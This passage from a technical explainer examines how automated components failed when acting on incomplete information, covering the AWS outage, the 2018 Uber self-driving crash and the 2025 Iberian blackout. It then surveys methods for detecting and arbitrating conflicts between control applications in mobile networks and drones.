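Health checks often failed that morning only because a server's network settings were late. A failed check usually means that the server has broken down and should be taken out of service. Other AWS services had similar trouble. Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, lost some internal servers after 7:04 am when they were terminated because of failed health checks, and it could not easily replace them while new launches were impaired. At Redshift, a data-analysis service, automation tried to replace servers whose credentials had expired. The replacements could not start, so some customers'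 clusters stayed unusable until 4:05 am the next day.

AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, but it then locked out legitimate customers because a component holding account information returned invalid data. The designers had made the site skip that component if it failed to respond, but they had not provided for an invalid response.

### The Uber test car's discarded tracking history

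On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system was travelling through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 mph. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

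The software was a pipeline of components in series:

1. Laser scanners, radar and cameras detected an object.
2. A classifier combined their data and labelled the object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
3. A path predictor estimated where the object would go. It used the goal typical of that kind of object, such as following the lane, together with the object's earlier positions, its tracking history.
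4. A motion planner adjusted the car's speed and steering to avoid the predicted path.

If the classifier changed an object's label, the path predictor stopped using the history recorded under the old label. For example, three readings taken half a second apart might place a pedestrian at 0, 0.7 and 1.4 metres from the kerb. A program can calculate from these that she is walking across the road at 1.4 metres a second. If her label then changes, the predictor has only her last position, which is equally consistent with crossing, standing still or walking along the road.

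The predictor then fell back on what was typical for the new label:

| New label | Predicted movement without a history |
|---|---|
| Vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane | Along the lane, with the traffic |
| "Other" | None, and no obstacle unless it is already directly in the car's path |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No assumed goal, though a crossing path could follow from further readings under the same label |

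None of these predictions had her crossing in front of the car. To predict that she would cross, the system had to keep detecting her and keep classifying her as a pedestrian. But her label kept changing, and each time it changed, the software discarded the sensor evidence it had just stored that she was moving sideways.

The lost seconds would have given the car enough time to stop. The system defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. At 45 mph the car covered about 20 metres a second, so it was roughly 110 metres away when it detected her. Braking that built up to 7 m/s² at the permitted rate would have stopped it in about 42 metres. Ignoring computer and brake delays, the car could therefore have stopped within both limits if it had begun braking slightly more than two seconds before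 it would have reached her.

By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, the situation had exceeded those limits. The system was also designed to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency while it verified the hazard. Such a pause can prevent violent braking after a false alarm, which matters when detections are still unreliable, but at 45 mph the car travels 20 metres in that second. The software also did not use emergency braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, because Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to do that.

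The operator was looking down towards her phone until about one second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The discarded history therefore explains why the automation failed, but only partly explains the death.

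The Volvo also had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This avoided a direct conflict over the brakes but removed an independent check for obstacles. The NTSB criticised Uber for deactivating Volvo's systems without replacing all their functions.

After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available while its own system was driving, so the separation between the two systems did not have to be permanent. Uber also changed its path prediction to keep an object's history when the object's label changes.

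### Why each disconnection in Spain raised the voltage

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their electricity. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the event as the first blackout in which excessive voltage made power plants disconnect one after another.

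The mechanism depends on reactive power. Besides the active power that does useful work, measured in megawatts (MW), an alternating-current grid carries power that flows back and forth between pieces of equipment. This is reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar). Equipment that produces it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, a set of lecture slides, explains that a transmission line does both. If V is the line's voltage, I its current, and a and b are constants, the net amount it produces is roughly

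Q = aV² − bI².

The voltage normally stays within a few per cent of its target, so a line's reactive power depends mostly on the current. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it and pushes the voltage up.

Most conventional power plants in Spain had to adjust their reactive power in response to the grid's voltage. Wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the active power they generated. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 20 Mvar for every 100 MW. If its output halves, so does its absorption, whatever the voltage.

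When such a plant disconnects because of high voltage, it stops absorbing reactive power. The lines that carried its output also become less loaded and so produce more reactive power. Both effects raise the voltage at the remaining plants, and one of those plants may then reach its own limit. A protective relay, which disconnects a plant when a measurement crosses a set limit, can therefore save that plant's equipment while causing the next disconnection.

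### The half hour before the collapse

The grid was already short of protection against rising voltage. Power and voltage oscillated twice, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Investigators traced the first oscillation to the control equipment of a solar plant in southern Spain. The second was a known pattern in which the Iberian grid oscillates against the grid in eastern Europe.

Operators followed their protocol by reconnecting transmission lines and cutting exports to France, and the oscillations died down. But these measures also spread less power over more lines, which raised the voltage. The export cut mainly reduced output from southern solar plants, so they also absorbed less reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had temporarily lowered the voltage. Operators in Spain switch these reactors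 by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected.

Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, reports in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that it asked for another gas-fired plant in the south to help control the voltage. The plant needed an hour and a half to start, and the blackout happened before it was running.

### Seventy-eight seconds of disconnections

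From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed steadily. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's 472-page report, explains that large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, which cut their absorption in proportion. Then plants began to drop off the grid:

| Time | What disconnected | Generation lost |
|---|---|---:|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units, some of which only reduced their output | 208 MW |
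| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada that served wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces | 928 MW |

These losses add up to 2,218 MW. During the first minute, the local networks also began drawing about 317 MW more from the main grid, partly because rooftop solar panels had cut out. The combined total was just over 2.5 GW in 78 seconds.

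The Granada transformer shows the mechanism most clearly. According to Red Eléctrica, it was absorbing 165 Mvar when it disconnected, and the voltage on the 400 kV grid then rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV, still below Spain's limit of 435 kV. The relay measured the voltage on the plants' side of the transformer, where the nominal level is 220 kV. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's adjustable setting was still suited to the low voltages of a few minutes earlier, so the voltage became too high on that side while it was still acceptable on the grid's side.

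Red Eléctrica calls this disconnection improper, though it has an interest in saying so because critics blame its planning for the blackout. But the ENTSO-E panel also found that the protection settings at many plants broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some relays had limits that were too low, and some acted immediately when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass.

Even correct settings left little margin between the grid's permitted maximum voltage and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, whereas elsewhere in Europe the 400 kV grid normally stays below 420 kV. Older plants had to stay connected only up to 435 kV, and newer ones up to 440 kV. An older plant could therefore disconnect, within the rules, as soon as the voltage passed the grid's permitted maximum.

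Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, used simulations based on a reconstruction of the grid at 12:30 to estimate how much generation the south could lose before the voltage rose uncontrollably. At the Carmona substation near Seville, this margin was 1,268 MW. The Granada and Badajoz losses together came to 1,082 MW, and the next group of disconnections took the total past the margin within about a second. If operators had reversed their line and reactor switching from the previous half hour, the margin would have been 2,964 MW. If the five gas plants that ran in Andalusia two days later had been running, it would have been 2,758 MW.

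Endesa and Iberdrola, two electricity companies that own plants in Spain, commissioned the study behind these figures. Rouco concludes that too few conventional plants were running in the south and centre. Red Eléctrica puts more weight on the running plants' failure to absorb the reactive power they were supposed to. The Government of Spain (2025) allowed that the operator may have scheduled too little voltage control, that the scheduled plants may have supplied too little, or both. The panel's findings support a combined explanation. It found that several large conventional plants had reached their required reactive power less than 75% of the time and faced no financial penalty for falling short. Spain's regulator has since opened proceedings against the operator and power companies.

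### Why load shedding could not help

Losing generation also lowers a grid's frequency, which is normally 50 Hz in Europe, because customers are then drawing more power than the plants supply. Automatic load shedding disconnects customers in steps until supply and demand match again.

In Spain, the first step, at 49.5 Hz, disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric storage plants. Another 588 MW of pumps followed at 49.3 Hz. At 49 Hz the system began to disconnect industrial customers and parts of the local networks. These steps started at about 12:33:19, one second after the last group of losses in the table.

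Each step reduced the shortage of active power, as its designers intended. But disconnecting motors and other loads also raises the voltage, because they usually absorb reactive power and because the lines that supply them then carry less current. The high voltage caused more power plants to disconnect, and the frequency fell again. The load-shedding relays acted on frequency alone, so they could not detect that the shortage came from a voltage problem that disconnecting loads would make worse.

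The same response, shedding load, had worked in December 2001, when Spain came close to the opposite kind of collapse, from low voltage. Demand was high, there was too little reactive power near the customers, and the voltage was falling. Shedding load also corrected the voltage, because voltage rises when demand falls. Rouco uses the comparison to distinguish low-voltage collapse, which gets worse as load increases, from high-voltage collapse, which gets worse as load decreases.

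The load shedding probably sped up a collapse that was already under way, but it is hard to say how much difference it made. Bialek and Red Eléctrica both say it pushed the voltage further up, while a Spanish government committee said only that it may have contributed, according to Modern Power Systems. The grid had already lost more than 2.5 GW by the time of the shedding, and Red Eléctrica considers that it was past saving. The ENTSO-E panel found that the shedding followed the rules, but that the rules dealt mainly with low frequency. Heavier rotating machinery would not have saved the grid by slowing the fall in frequency, because Spain and Portugal still lost step with the rest of Europe in the panel's simulations.

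The final separations took less than four seconds, according to times that Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives from the panel's earlier factual report. The link to Morocco disconnected at 12:33:20.5. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21.5, which kept the collapse from spreading north. A direct-current cable to France stayed on until 12:33:24. Operators had set it to a constant flow half an hour earlier to help calm the oscillations, so it kept exporting 1,000 MW from a grid that was running out of power.

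### What information each component had when it acted

| Component | Information it acted on | Relevant fact it did not use |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's slow Enactor | Its plan had been the newer one when it started | Another Enactor had since applied a much newer plan |
| DynamoDB's clean-up process | The plan was many generations old | The plan had just come back into use |
| AWS's load-balancer automation | A server had failed its health check | The server's network settings had not arrived |
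| Uber's path predictor | The object's new label and present position | Its earlier positions |
| A power plant's overvoltage relay | The voltage where the relay was connected | Disconnecting would raise the voltage at other plants |
| Spain's load-shedding relays | The grid's frequency | The voltage was too high |

In the first four cases, the missing information was available. An Enactor could have read the directory again immediately before writing to it, and the clean-up process could have checked which plan was in use. AWS's network component had a queue of settings still to deliver. Uber's software had recorded the pedestrian's earlier positions, and one of Uber's changes was to keep them. Much of the remedy for these components is to pass on information the pipeline already holds, or to read it again just before acting.

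That would help less with the overvoltage relays. A relay has to protect its plant from damage within a fraction of a second, and it cannot calculate how the rest of the grid will respond. Even with that information, staying connected might have put the equipment at risk. The panel's recommendations therefore concentrate on controlling the grid's voltage so that fewer relays reach their limits. Wind and solar plants should adjust their reactive power to the voltage, reactors should switch on automatically, and Spain should keep its grid below 420 kV. Grid operators should also check that the relays' limits and delays are right.

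Investigators often could not establish what a relay had measured. The panel's factual report gave no cause for the two disconnections near Badajoz or for most of those in the following second. Grid operators could not observe the rooftop solar panels, and the evidence that high voltage had switched them off came from the records of two equipment manufacturers.

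## Detecting conflicts and choosing between commands

Fresher information would have prevented the DynamoDB outage, but it cannot resolve a conflict between components whose requirements cannot all be met. Someone has to find such a conflict, preferably before it does harm, and then decide which command the equipment should carry out or what it should do instead. Engineers call this decision arbitration.

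### Tracing conflicts through a graph

Mobile network engineers can record what they know about interactions as a graph. Lines connect each application to the parameters it sets, and each parameter to the performance measures it affects. Suppose three applications manage a cell:

- The energy-saving application sets the transmit power and monitors energy use.
- The coverage application sets the transmit power and the antenna tilt, and monitors signal strength.
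- The handover application sets the cell individual offset and monitors failed handovers.

The engineers have recorded that power affects energy use and signal strength, tilt affects signal strength and failed handovers, and the offset affects failed handovers. The table shows the number of recorded routes from each application to each measure.

| Application | Energy use | Signal strength | Failed handovers |
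|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Energy saving | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Handover | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For a large network, a computer can use matrices to count the routes from each application to each measure. Let A contain a 1 wherever an application sets a parameter, and B a 1 wherever a parameter affects a measure, with zeros elsewhere. The product AB then gives the number of routes.

In the graph, the energy-saving and coverage applications both have a line to transmit power, so they could conflict directly. The coverage and handover applications share no parameter, but they could conflict indirectly because both have a path to failed handovers, one through tilt and the other through the offset. The graph does not show whether the effects are large or whether they oppose each other, so engineers still have to examine each possible conflict.

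The zero in the energy-saving row is wrong, because lower power can make more handovers fail. A search of the graph can't find this implicit conflict unless someone has recorded a link from power to failed handovers.

*Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes a detector that stores such links in lookup tables. It also keeps lists of the parameters that changed recently and the measures that are outside their limits. If too many handovers fail just after a change in tilt, the detector reports an indirect conflict, because the tables link tilt to handover failures. If the failures follow a change in power alone, it reports an implicit conflict.

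That report comes only after the harm has occurred. The survey by Wadud and colleagues describes an earlier design with the same limitation. That design can detect direct and indirect conflicts before a command takes effect, but implicit ones only afterwards. Even then, a rise in traffic, rather than the change in power, may have caused the failures.

### Profiling applications in a sandbox

*Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) describes PACIFISTA, a testing framework for O-RAN that measures what each application does before an operator deploys it. Each application runs alone in a sandbox while PACIFISTA records the settings it applies and the resulting performance. For each setting and performance measure, PACIFISTA then draws a cumulative curve showing the share of time the value was at or below each level.

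PACIFISTA uses two measures to compare the curves of two applications. The first is the largest vertical gap between the curves, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. If one application allocates ten or fewer blocks of radio capacity 95% of the time, and the other does so 5% of the time, the gap at ten blocks is 0.90. The second is the area between the curves divided by the range of values, which also reflects how far apart the allocations are.

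Brach del Prever and colleagues tried this with an energy-saving application and a throughput application on Colosseum, a testbed that emulates radio conditions, using one base station and three users. The applications' allocations of radio capacity differed almost completely, with a largest gap of 0.99, but the largest gap was only 0.34 for throughput and 0.13 for the amount of data waiting to be sent. The severity score, which averages the area-based distances for those last two measures, was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because traffic was so light, users would have noticed little difference between the applications.

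Because the profiles include performance as well as settings, they can reveal a link that is missing from the graph. For example, handovers might fail more often under the energy-saving application than under any other. But the sandbox has to reproduce the conditions in which this happens, and profiles of individual applications do not show what two applications do together.

Brach del Prever and colleagues therefore tried to predict the combined result. Since a later command replaces an earlier one, an application that acts more often controls a shared parameter for more of the time. If application i acts every τᵢ seconds and has the cumulative curve Fᵢ, the predicted curve is

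F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x), where wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σ(1/τⱼ).

An application that acts every 2 seconds gets a weight of 5/6 against one that acts every 10 seconds. In three trials with both applications running, the largest gap between the predicted and measured curves ranged from 0.08 to 0.17 for throughput and from 0.21 to 0.45 for allocated capacity. Throughput was easier to predict because the two applications' separate curves were already close.

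The prediction was least accurate when the energy-saving application acted more often. That application changed the allocation in small steps and always left enough capacity to meet requests, so the allocation rarely fell as low as the prediction implied. The formula assumes that each application behaves the same way alongside others as it does alone, which is least likely when the applications interact strongly. The formula also needs a correction for timing. If two applications both act once a second and one always acts just after the other, the earlier command has almost no effect.

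### Classifiers trained on conflict graphs

Drawing the graph by hand becomes impractical with hundreds of applications, so researchers have trained models to infer missing links or to recognise conflicts from the graph's current state. Many of these models use graph neural networks, which combine information from neighbouring points in a graph.

The survey by Wadud and colleagues lists the test settings for many of these studies, and most of the settings are artificial. In 2025, Zolghadr and colleagues used synthetic data to test a method that learns which parameters affect which measures, then adds each application's links from the controller's records. In 2026, Al Shami and colleagues classified each moment as conflicting or not on five synthetic datasets in which 10% to 40% of cases were conflicts, but did not compare their classifier with any other detector. A classifier can do well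 on such data by learning the rules of the program that generated it.

High scores can also mislead for other reasons. Gelban and colleagues collected 22.6 million labelled events to train detectors of control messages that arrive out of order. Where such faults made up most of the data, the detectors usually scored within 0.001 of what always answering "fault" would score. Another system, presented as using a language model to find contradictory service requests, was 93% accurate. But fixed text-matching rules made the comparisons and the language model explained the results, so it is unclear how much the model contributed.

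Some studies use more realistic settings. Armstrong and colleagues used historical data from about 800 cells to predict how a proposed change would affect performance. Sinha and colleagues tested written rules on radio hardware with five commercial phones. The survey concludes that simple methods have been tested more on physical equipment than graph-based ones. It finds no shared benchmark for any of the three conflict types, partly because traffic and radio conditions can produce the same symptoms as a conflict.

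### Finding links that no data show

All these methods depend on somebody having recorded or measured an effect. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, starts from the harm that the system must avoid. Analysts draw the control loops, including who commands what and which readings come back. They then consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. Here is what they might write for the command "lower the cell's transmit power":

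| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| A component gives it when it is harmful | Load balancing is moving phones into the cell |
| No component gives it when the system needs it | The cell is on battery power and goes dead early |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The power drops before a neighbouring cell has extended its coverage |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The power stays low after the morning traffic returns |

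The analysts next ask how each case could happen. In the first case, the energy-saving application might have no data on planned handovers. Engineers can then add a link between power and failed handovers to the graph, along with a requirement that the application must not lower the power of a cell that is receiving phones. The third row also describes the DynamoDB fault, in which an Enactor applied a plan too late.

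STPA does not require a record of past failures, so a team can use it before the system exists. It does not estimate how likely a failure is, and its results depend on what the analysts think to ask. Learned components make the last step harder because no one can tell from their weights which conditions would lead to a harmful command.

### A drone between a pursuer and a boundary

After a detector finds a conflict, an arbiter has to choose a command. The methods for choosing are easiest to compare on one example, simplified from a case in *Synthesis-Based Resolution of Feature Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gafford, Dürschmid and colleagues, 2020).

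A drone is 3 metres west of a boundary that it must not cross. Another drone, 5 metres to the west, is chasing it at 1.5 metres a second. Two safety components control the first drone, whose top speed is 2 metres a second:

- The boundary component must keep it at least 3 metres from the boundary, and commands full speed west.
- The evasion component must keep it at least 4 metres from the pursuer, and commands full speed east.

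The table shows the position after one second, if the drone changes speed instantly and the pursuer keeps its course.

| Command | Distance to boundary (at least 3 m) | Distance to pursuer (at least 4 m) |
|---|---:|---:|
| East at 2 m/s | 1.0 m | 5.5 m |
| West at 2 m/s | 5.0 m | 1.5 m |
| Hover | 3.0 m | 3.5 m |
| North at 2 m/s | 3.0 m | 4.03 m |

Neither offered command meets both requirements, and nor does their average, which is to hover.

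### Fixed priority and fixed rules

The simplest arbiter ranks the components and uses the command from the highest-ranked one. If evasion ranks first, the drone flies east and ends up 1 metre from the boundary, which it would cross within another second. If the boundary ranks first, the drone flies west and ends up 1.5 metres from its pursuer. Fixed priority needs no predictions and almost no computing time, and engineers know in advance which component will take precedence. However, it ignores the lower-ranked requirement, no matter how badly the chosen command violates it.

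A ranking also needs revision whenever someone adds a component. Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, avoid this by giving each shared variable its own rule, such as taking the lowest or the average of the requested values. The same rule applies whichever features send the requests. If two variables depend on each other, one rule can use the other's result. In their car example, the speed rule uses the chosen steering angle so that the car does not turn too fast. They report smooth behaviour in simulations with 15 car features.

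A fixed rule can still be wrong in a situation its designers did not expect. In *Property-Driven Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions*, Raghavan, Watanabe and colleagues (2018) simulated three cars in one lane. The middle car's cruise control requested more speed and its speed-limit control requested less. The arbiter always chose the lower acceleration, on the assumption that slower is safer. When the car behind sped up, the middle car did not move away, and the two collided after about 45 seconds.

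### Choosing the best command on offer

Raghavan and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with an arbiter that uses a model of the surroundings to predict the effects of each requested command. The arbiter then picks the command that best satisfies a stated property, even if none satisfies it fully.

For the drone, the property could be that its distances from the boundary and the pursuer both stay above their limits, and the arbiter could score each command by the worse of the two margins. Flying east leaves the drone 2 metres too close to the boundary, and flying west leaves it 2.5 metres too close to the pursuer, so the arbiter chooses east. If the pursuer had started 6 metres away, flying west would have left the drone only 1.5 metres too close, and the arbiter would have chosen west. No fixed ranking of the components could produce both decisions.

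In the three-car simulation, the property required the time to the next possible collision to stay above a minimum. The new arbiter alternated between the two controls, speeding the middle car up when the car behind came close and slowing it down when it got close to the car in front. The cars settled at similar speeds without crashing.

A second scenario had a slower car in front and a partial-braking feature instead of speed-limit control. The arbiter only delayed the first collision, from about 17.5 seconds to just over 20, because neither available command could have prevented it.

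### Computing a new command

Flying north would solve the drone's problem, but neither component has asked for it. Gafford and colleagues let the arbiter consider commands that no component has offered. It predicts the result of each candidate a, scores how well each requirement Rᵢ would hold, and chooses the command with the highest weighted total:

maximise w₁ρ₁(a) + w₂ρ₂(a) + … + wₙρₙ(a).

Here ρᵢ is the margin by which the requirement holds, or a negative number if the command breaks it. Margins may be in metres or seconds, so the arbiter first converts them to a common scale from −2 to 1. Large violations lower the score disproportionately, so a comfortable margin on one requirement is less likely to offset a serious breach of another.

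The arbiter cannot test every possible velocity, so Gafford and colleagues restrict it to values between the commanded velocities along each axis. This restriction would miss the solution in the simplified example, since a search between due east and due west never includes north. In their own example, the pursuer chases the drone diagonally towards a corner and the two components command opposite diagonal velocities, so the search covers a square of velocities that includes every direction.

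With about 660 candidates and equal weights, the arbiter there sends the drone along one of the walls. The boundary requirement scores 1 and the evasion requirement −0.92, for a weighted total of 0.04. A positive total does not mean that every requirement holds, however. After a second, the drone would still be only about 1.4 metres from the pursuer, when it should be at least 4 metres away.

Gafford and colleagues compared this method with fixed priority and with choosing the best offered command. They simulated 500 starting situations under each method, with four safety components and randomly varied weights. The computed commands did better overall than fixed priority, by 0.40 standard deviations. The drone kept to the boundary better (0.74) and stayed farther from its pursuer (0.57), but it did worse at staying clear of the ground (−0.43) because the arbiter gave up some of a large safety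 margin there to reduce violations elsewhere.

Computing a new command had a smaller advantage over choosing the best offered command than over fixed priority. Over whole flights, the difference was not statistically significant, because most of the time there was no conflict. During conflicts, the total score fell by about 1.47 points when the arbiter could only pick an offered command, and about 0.29 points less when it could compute a new one. Much of the benefit over fixed priority may therefore come from predicting the consequences of commands rather than from computing new ones.

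### Weakening requirements and bargaining

Now suppose buildings block the way north and south, so the drone can fly only east or west. Let v be its eastward speed. After one second it is 3 − v metres from the boundary and 3.5 + v metres from the pursuer. The boundary requirement holds only if v ≤ 0 and the evasion requirement only if v ≥ 0.5, so no speed satisfies both.

In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, Chu, Shedden and colleagues relax the requirements by the smallest total amount that makes them compatible, which is 0.5 metres here. Flying east at 0.25 metres a second would reduce each distance limit by 0.25 metres, while hovering would take the whole 0.5 metres from the evasion requirement. Because both options relax the requirements by the same total, the designers also set a minimum for each requirement. If the drone must never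 come within 2.9 metres of the boundary, it can fly east at no more than 0.1 metres a second, and the limit for the pursuer has to drop to 3.6 metres or less.

Chu and colleagues tested this on two simulated drones, with 25 random scenarios for each. A delivery drone carrying an organ for transplant could delay its battery-saving landing from 40% charge to 20%, but could not relax its delivery deadline. A surveillance drone could let a pursuer come within 2 metres instead of 10. On average, weakening satisfied the requirements better than fixed priority for both drones.

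However, it could not guarantee the floors, because in some scenarios the surveillance drone was already bound to cross the boundary and no permitted weakening could help. Even so, the worst violation was about half as large as under fixed priority. Chu and colleagues advise that if one requirement is critical, always obeying the component responsible for it may be better.

Bargaining methods start from what each component stands to gain. In the drone's corridor, the worst outcomes are 1 metre from the boundary, if the drone flies east at full speed, and 1.5 metres from the pursuer, if it flies west. Compared with these, a speed of v gives the boundary component a gain of 2 − v metres and the evasion component a gain of 2 + v. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the gains:

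(2 − v)(2 + v) = 4 − v².

The product is largest at v = 0, so the drone hovers. The sum of the gains is 4 at every speed, so maximising it would not determine which speed to choose. With unequal weights, maximising the sum would send the drone at full speed in one direction, as fixed priority does.

The weighted Nash solution uses the weights as exponents. If the boundary component has weight a and the evasion component 1 − a, the best velocity is v = 2 − 4a. With a boundary weight of 0.6, the drone flies west at 0.4 metres a second, which leaves it 3.4 metres from the boundary and 3.1 metres from the pursuer.

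Network researchers have used this approach when each function reports how well different settings suit it. In studies surveyed by Wadud and colleagues, adding weights improved results by up to 7.7% in a synthetic example with two functions, but by only 2% in a simulation of Hamburg's network.

False reports from components can distort the choice of command. If the evasion component falsely reported that distances below 3 metres had no value, its stated gain would be 0.5 + v. The product would then be largest at v = 0.75, and the drone would fly towards the boundary instead of hovering. In a five-cell network simulation, one function's false reports reduced overall performance by up to 10%. None of the network studies in the survey used a mechanism that makes honest reporting each function's best strategy.

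### When the arbiter's predictions are wrong

Every method except fixed rules needs an estimate of what a command will do. An O-RAN operator can get one from a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real network. If the twin drifts from the real network, the arbiter may choose badly without any sign of a fault.

*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) examines a conflict over transmit power. The energy-saving application requests 10 dBm (0.01 watts), and the throughput application requests 46 dBm (about 40 watts). The arbiter tests 21 settings across this range on the digital twin and scores each by the network's total throughput minus a penalty for power.

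After each decision, the arbiter compares the twin's predicted score with the real one and keeps a running average of the error. If the average passes a threshold, the arbiter stops using the twin and returns to the setting that has scored best on the real network. It does not blend that setting with the twin's choice, because an intermediate power can be worse than either. In these simulations, throughput dipped at powers between about 35 and 39 dBm, where interference with neighbouring cells was strong, and partly recovered at full power.

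When Almohammedi and colleagues gave the twin a 10 dB error in the neighbouring cells' power, an arbiter that relied on the twin without checking it achieved about 53 Mbit/s, compared with about 64 Mbit/s for one that checked it. Averaged over all levels of drift and energy charges, the arbiter that never checked the twin did worse than always granting the energy-saving request.

The test favoured the method in several ways. The "real" network was the same simulation as the twin, apart from the deliberate error. The twin was perfect for the first ten steps, which gave the arbiter good settings to fall back on, and the best setting did not change later. Almohammedi and colleagues also chose the error threshold using the same runs they reported as results.

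The 2026 triage method by Wadud and colleagues asks whether a conflict needs any action. A coverage application requests 1 dB more power and an energy-saving application 1 dB less, so the predicted signal strength is the present one. The signal must not fall below −95 dBm. In earlier runs, 95% of predictions were within 3.36 dB of the result. The arbiter adds and subtracts this margin:

- At −90 dBm, the range is −93.36 to −86.64. Even the pessimistic end is acceptable, so both commands go through.
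- At −95 dBm, the range extends to both sides of the limit. The arbiter holds back the power cut and waits for the next reading half a second later.
- At −102 dBm, even the optimistic end is too low, so the arbiter blocks the cut.

After two delays, the arbiter permits only as much of the cut as the pessimistic estimate allows. For example, at −92.5 dBm, adding the 1 dB increase and subtracting the 3.36 dB error margin gives −94.86 dBm. This is 0.14 dB above the limit, so the energy-saving application gets 0.14 dB of the 1 dB cut it requested.

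If future errors resemble past ones, the method should let both commands through and the signal be below the limit in at most 5% of all cases. This never happened in simulations with 13 base stations and 117 phones. The paper also reports 30% fewer interventions than fixed priority, but that figure doesn't count delays, which also hold back commands. In the same run, the method changed the commands in 381 of 400 conflicts, only 4.75% fewer than fixed priority.

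The signal was too weak at 58% of decisions with triage and 79% with fixed priority. The paper does not adequately explain this gap, since fixed priority always blocked the power cut, while triage sometimes allowed it.

### A central arbiter or cooperative training

Instead of placing an arbiter between the components and the equipment, designers can train the components together so that they learn not to interfere. A central arbiter acts only after the components have issued incompatible commands, and its choices are only as good as its model or ranking. Joint training can prevent many of these conflicts, and jointly trained radio applications have outperformed separately trained ones in simulation.

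Joint training reduces conflicts only among the components that trained together, and only in the conditions they trained for. Adding an application or changing the traffic may bring conflicts back, and retraining requires access to components that competing vendors may keep closed. In their survey, Wadud and colleagues found that studies of joint learning reported stable training, but none guaranteed in general that training would converge. An arbiter can handle closed components, and it can block a command regardless of why the command was issued.

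The survey does not find either learned or fixed coordination to be generally better. The practical case for a central arbiter is stronger. Operators need a point where they can refuse a command, even if the components have learned to cooperate, and researchers have already tested simple priority and blocking schemes on physical controllers. Joint training can reduce how often the arbiter has to act.

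A central arbiter is limited by its speed. In one O-RAN test, a language model took about 9 seconds to turn an operator's request into a policy, while the controller processed a command in 0.7 milliseconds. Near-real-time applications act within a second, so a language model could set their policies but could not check each command in time.

### Checking whether the resolution worked

Researchers rarely check what happened after an arbiter intervened. In their November 2026 survey, Wadud and colleagues list 38 papers on resolving conflicts but only five on verifying the result, tracing its cause and feeding it back. One of those five is a proposal without an implementation. They found no study that detected an implicit conflict on a testbed, resolved it, enforced the decision and verified the effect.

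A before-and-after comparison alone does not show how much an intervention helped. Suppose an arbiter blocks a power cut and failed handovers fall from 4% to 3%. If they also fall from 4% to 3.2% in similar cells where no arbiter acted, most of the improvement probably came from lighter traffic and about 0.2 percentage points from the intervention. One of the five papers, by Riggio, includes this kind of comparison in a method for ranking the possible causes of a change. When the evidence cannot separate two applications' effects, the method reports shared responsibility.

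*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses which applications run together and checks the result. One language-model agent selects applications to meet an operator's requests, such as keeping a delay below 400 milliseconds. After deployment, the system checks whether all requests, old and new, are being met. If any is not, a second agent looks for the cause, and the first agent uses that diagnosis to choose again.

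The benchmark had 17 applications and ten cases, each run five times. The best version met all the limits in 28.6% more cases than earlier methods. With a weaker language model, adding the diagnosis agent increased the number of successful cases by half and cut the average number of deployment attempts by about a third. Ten cases are too few to show how often this would work in a real network, where each failed attempt would affect users before the agents could correct it.

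## Limiting what each component may do

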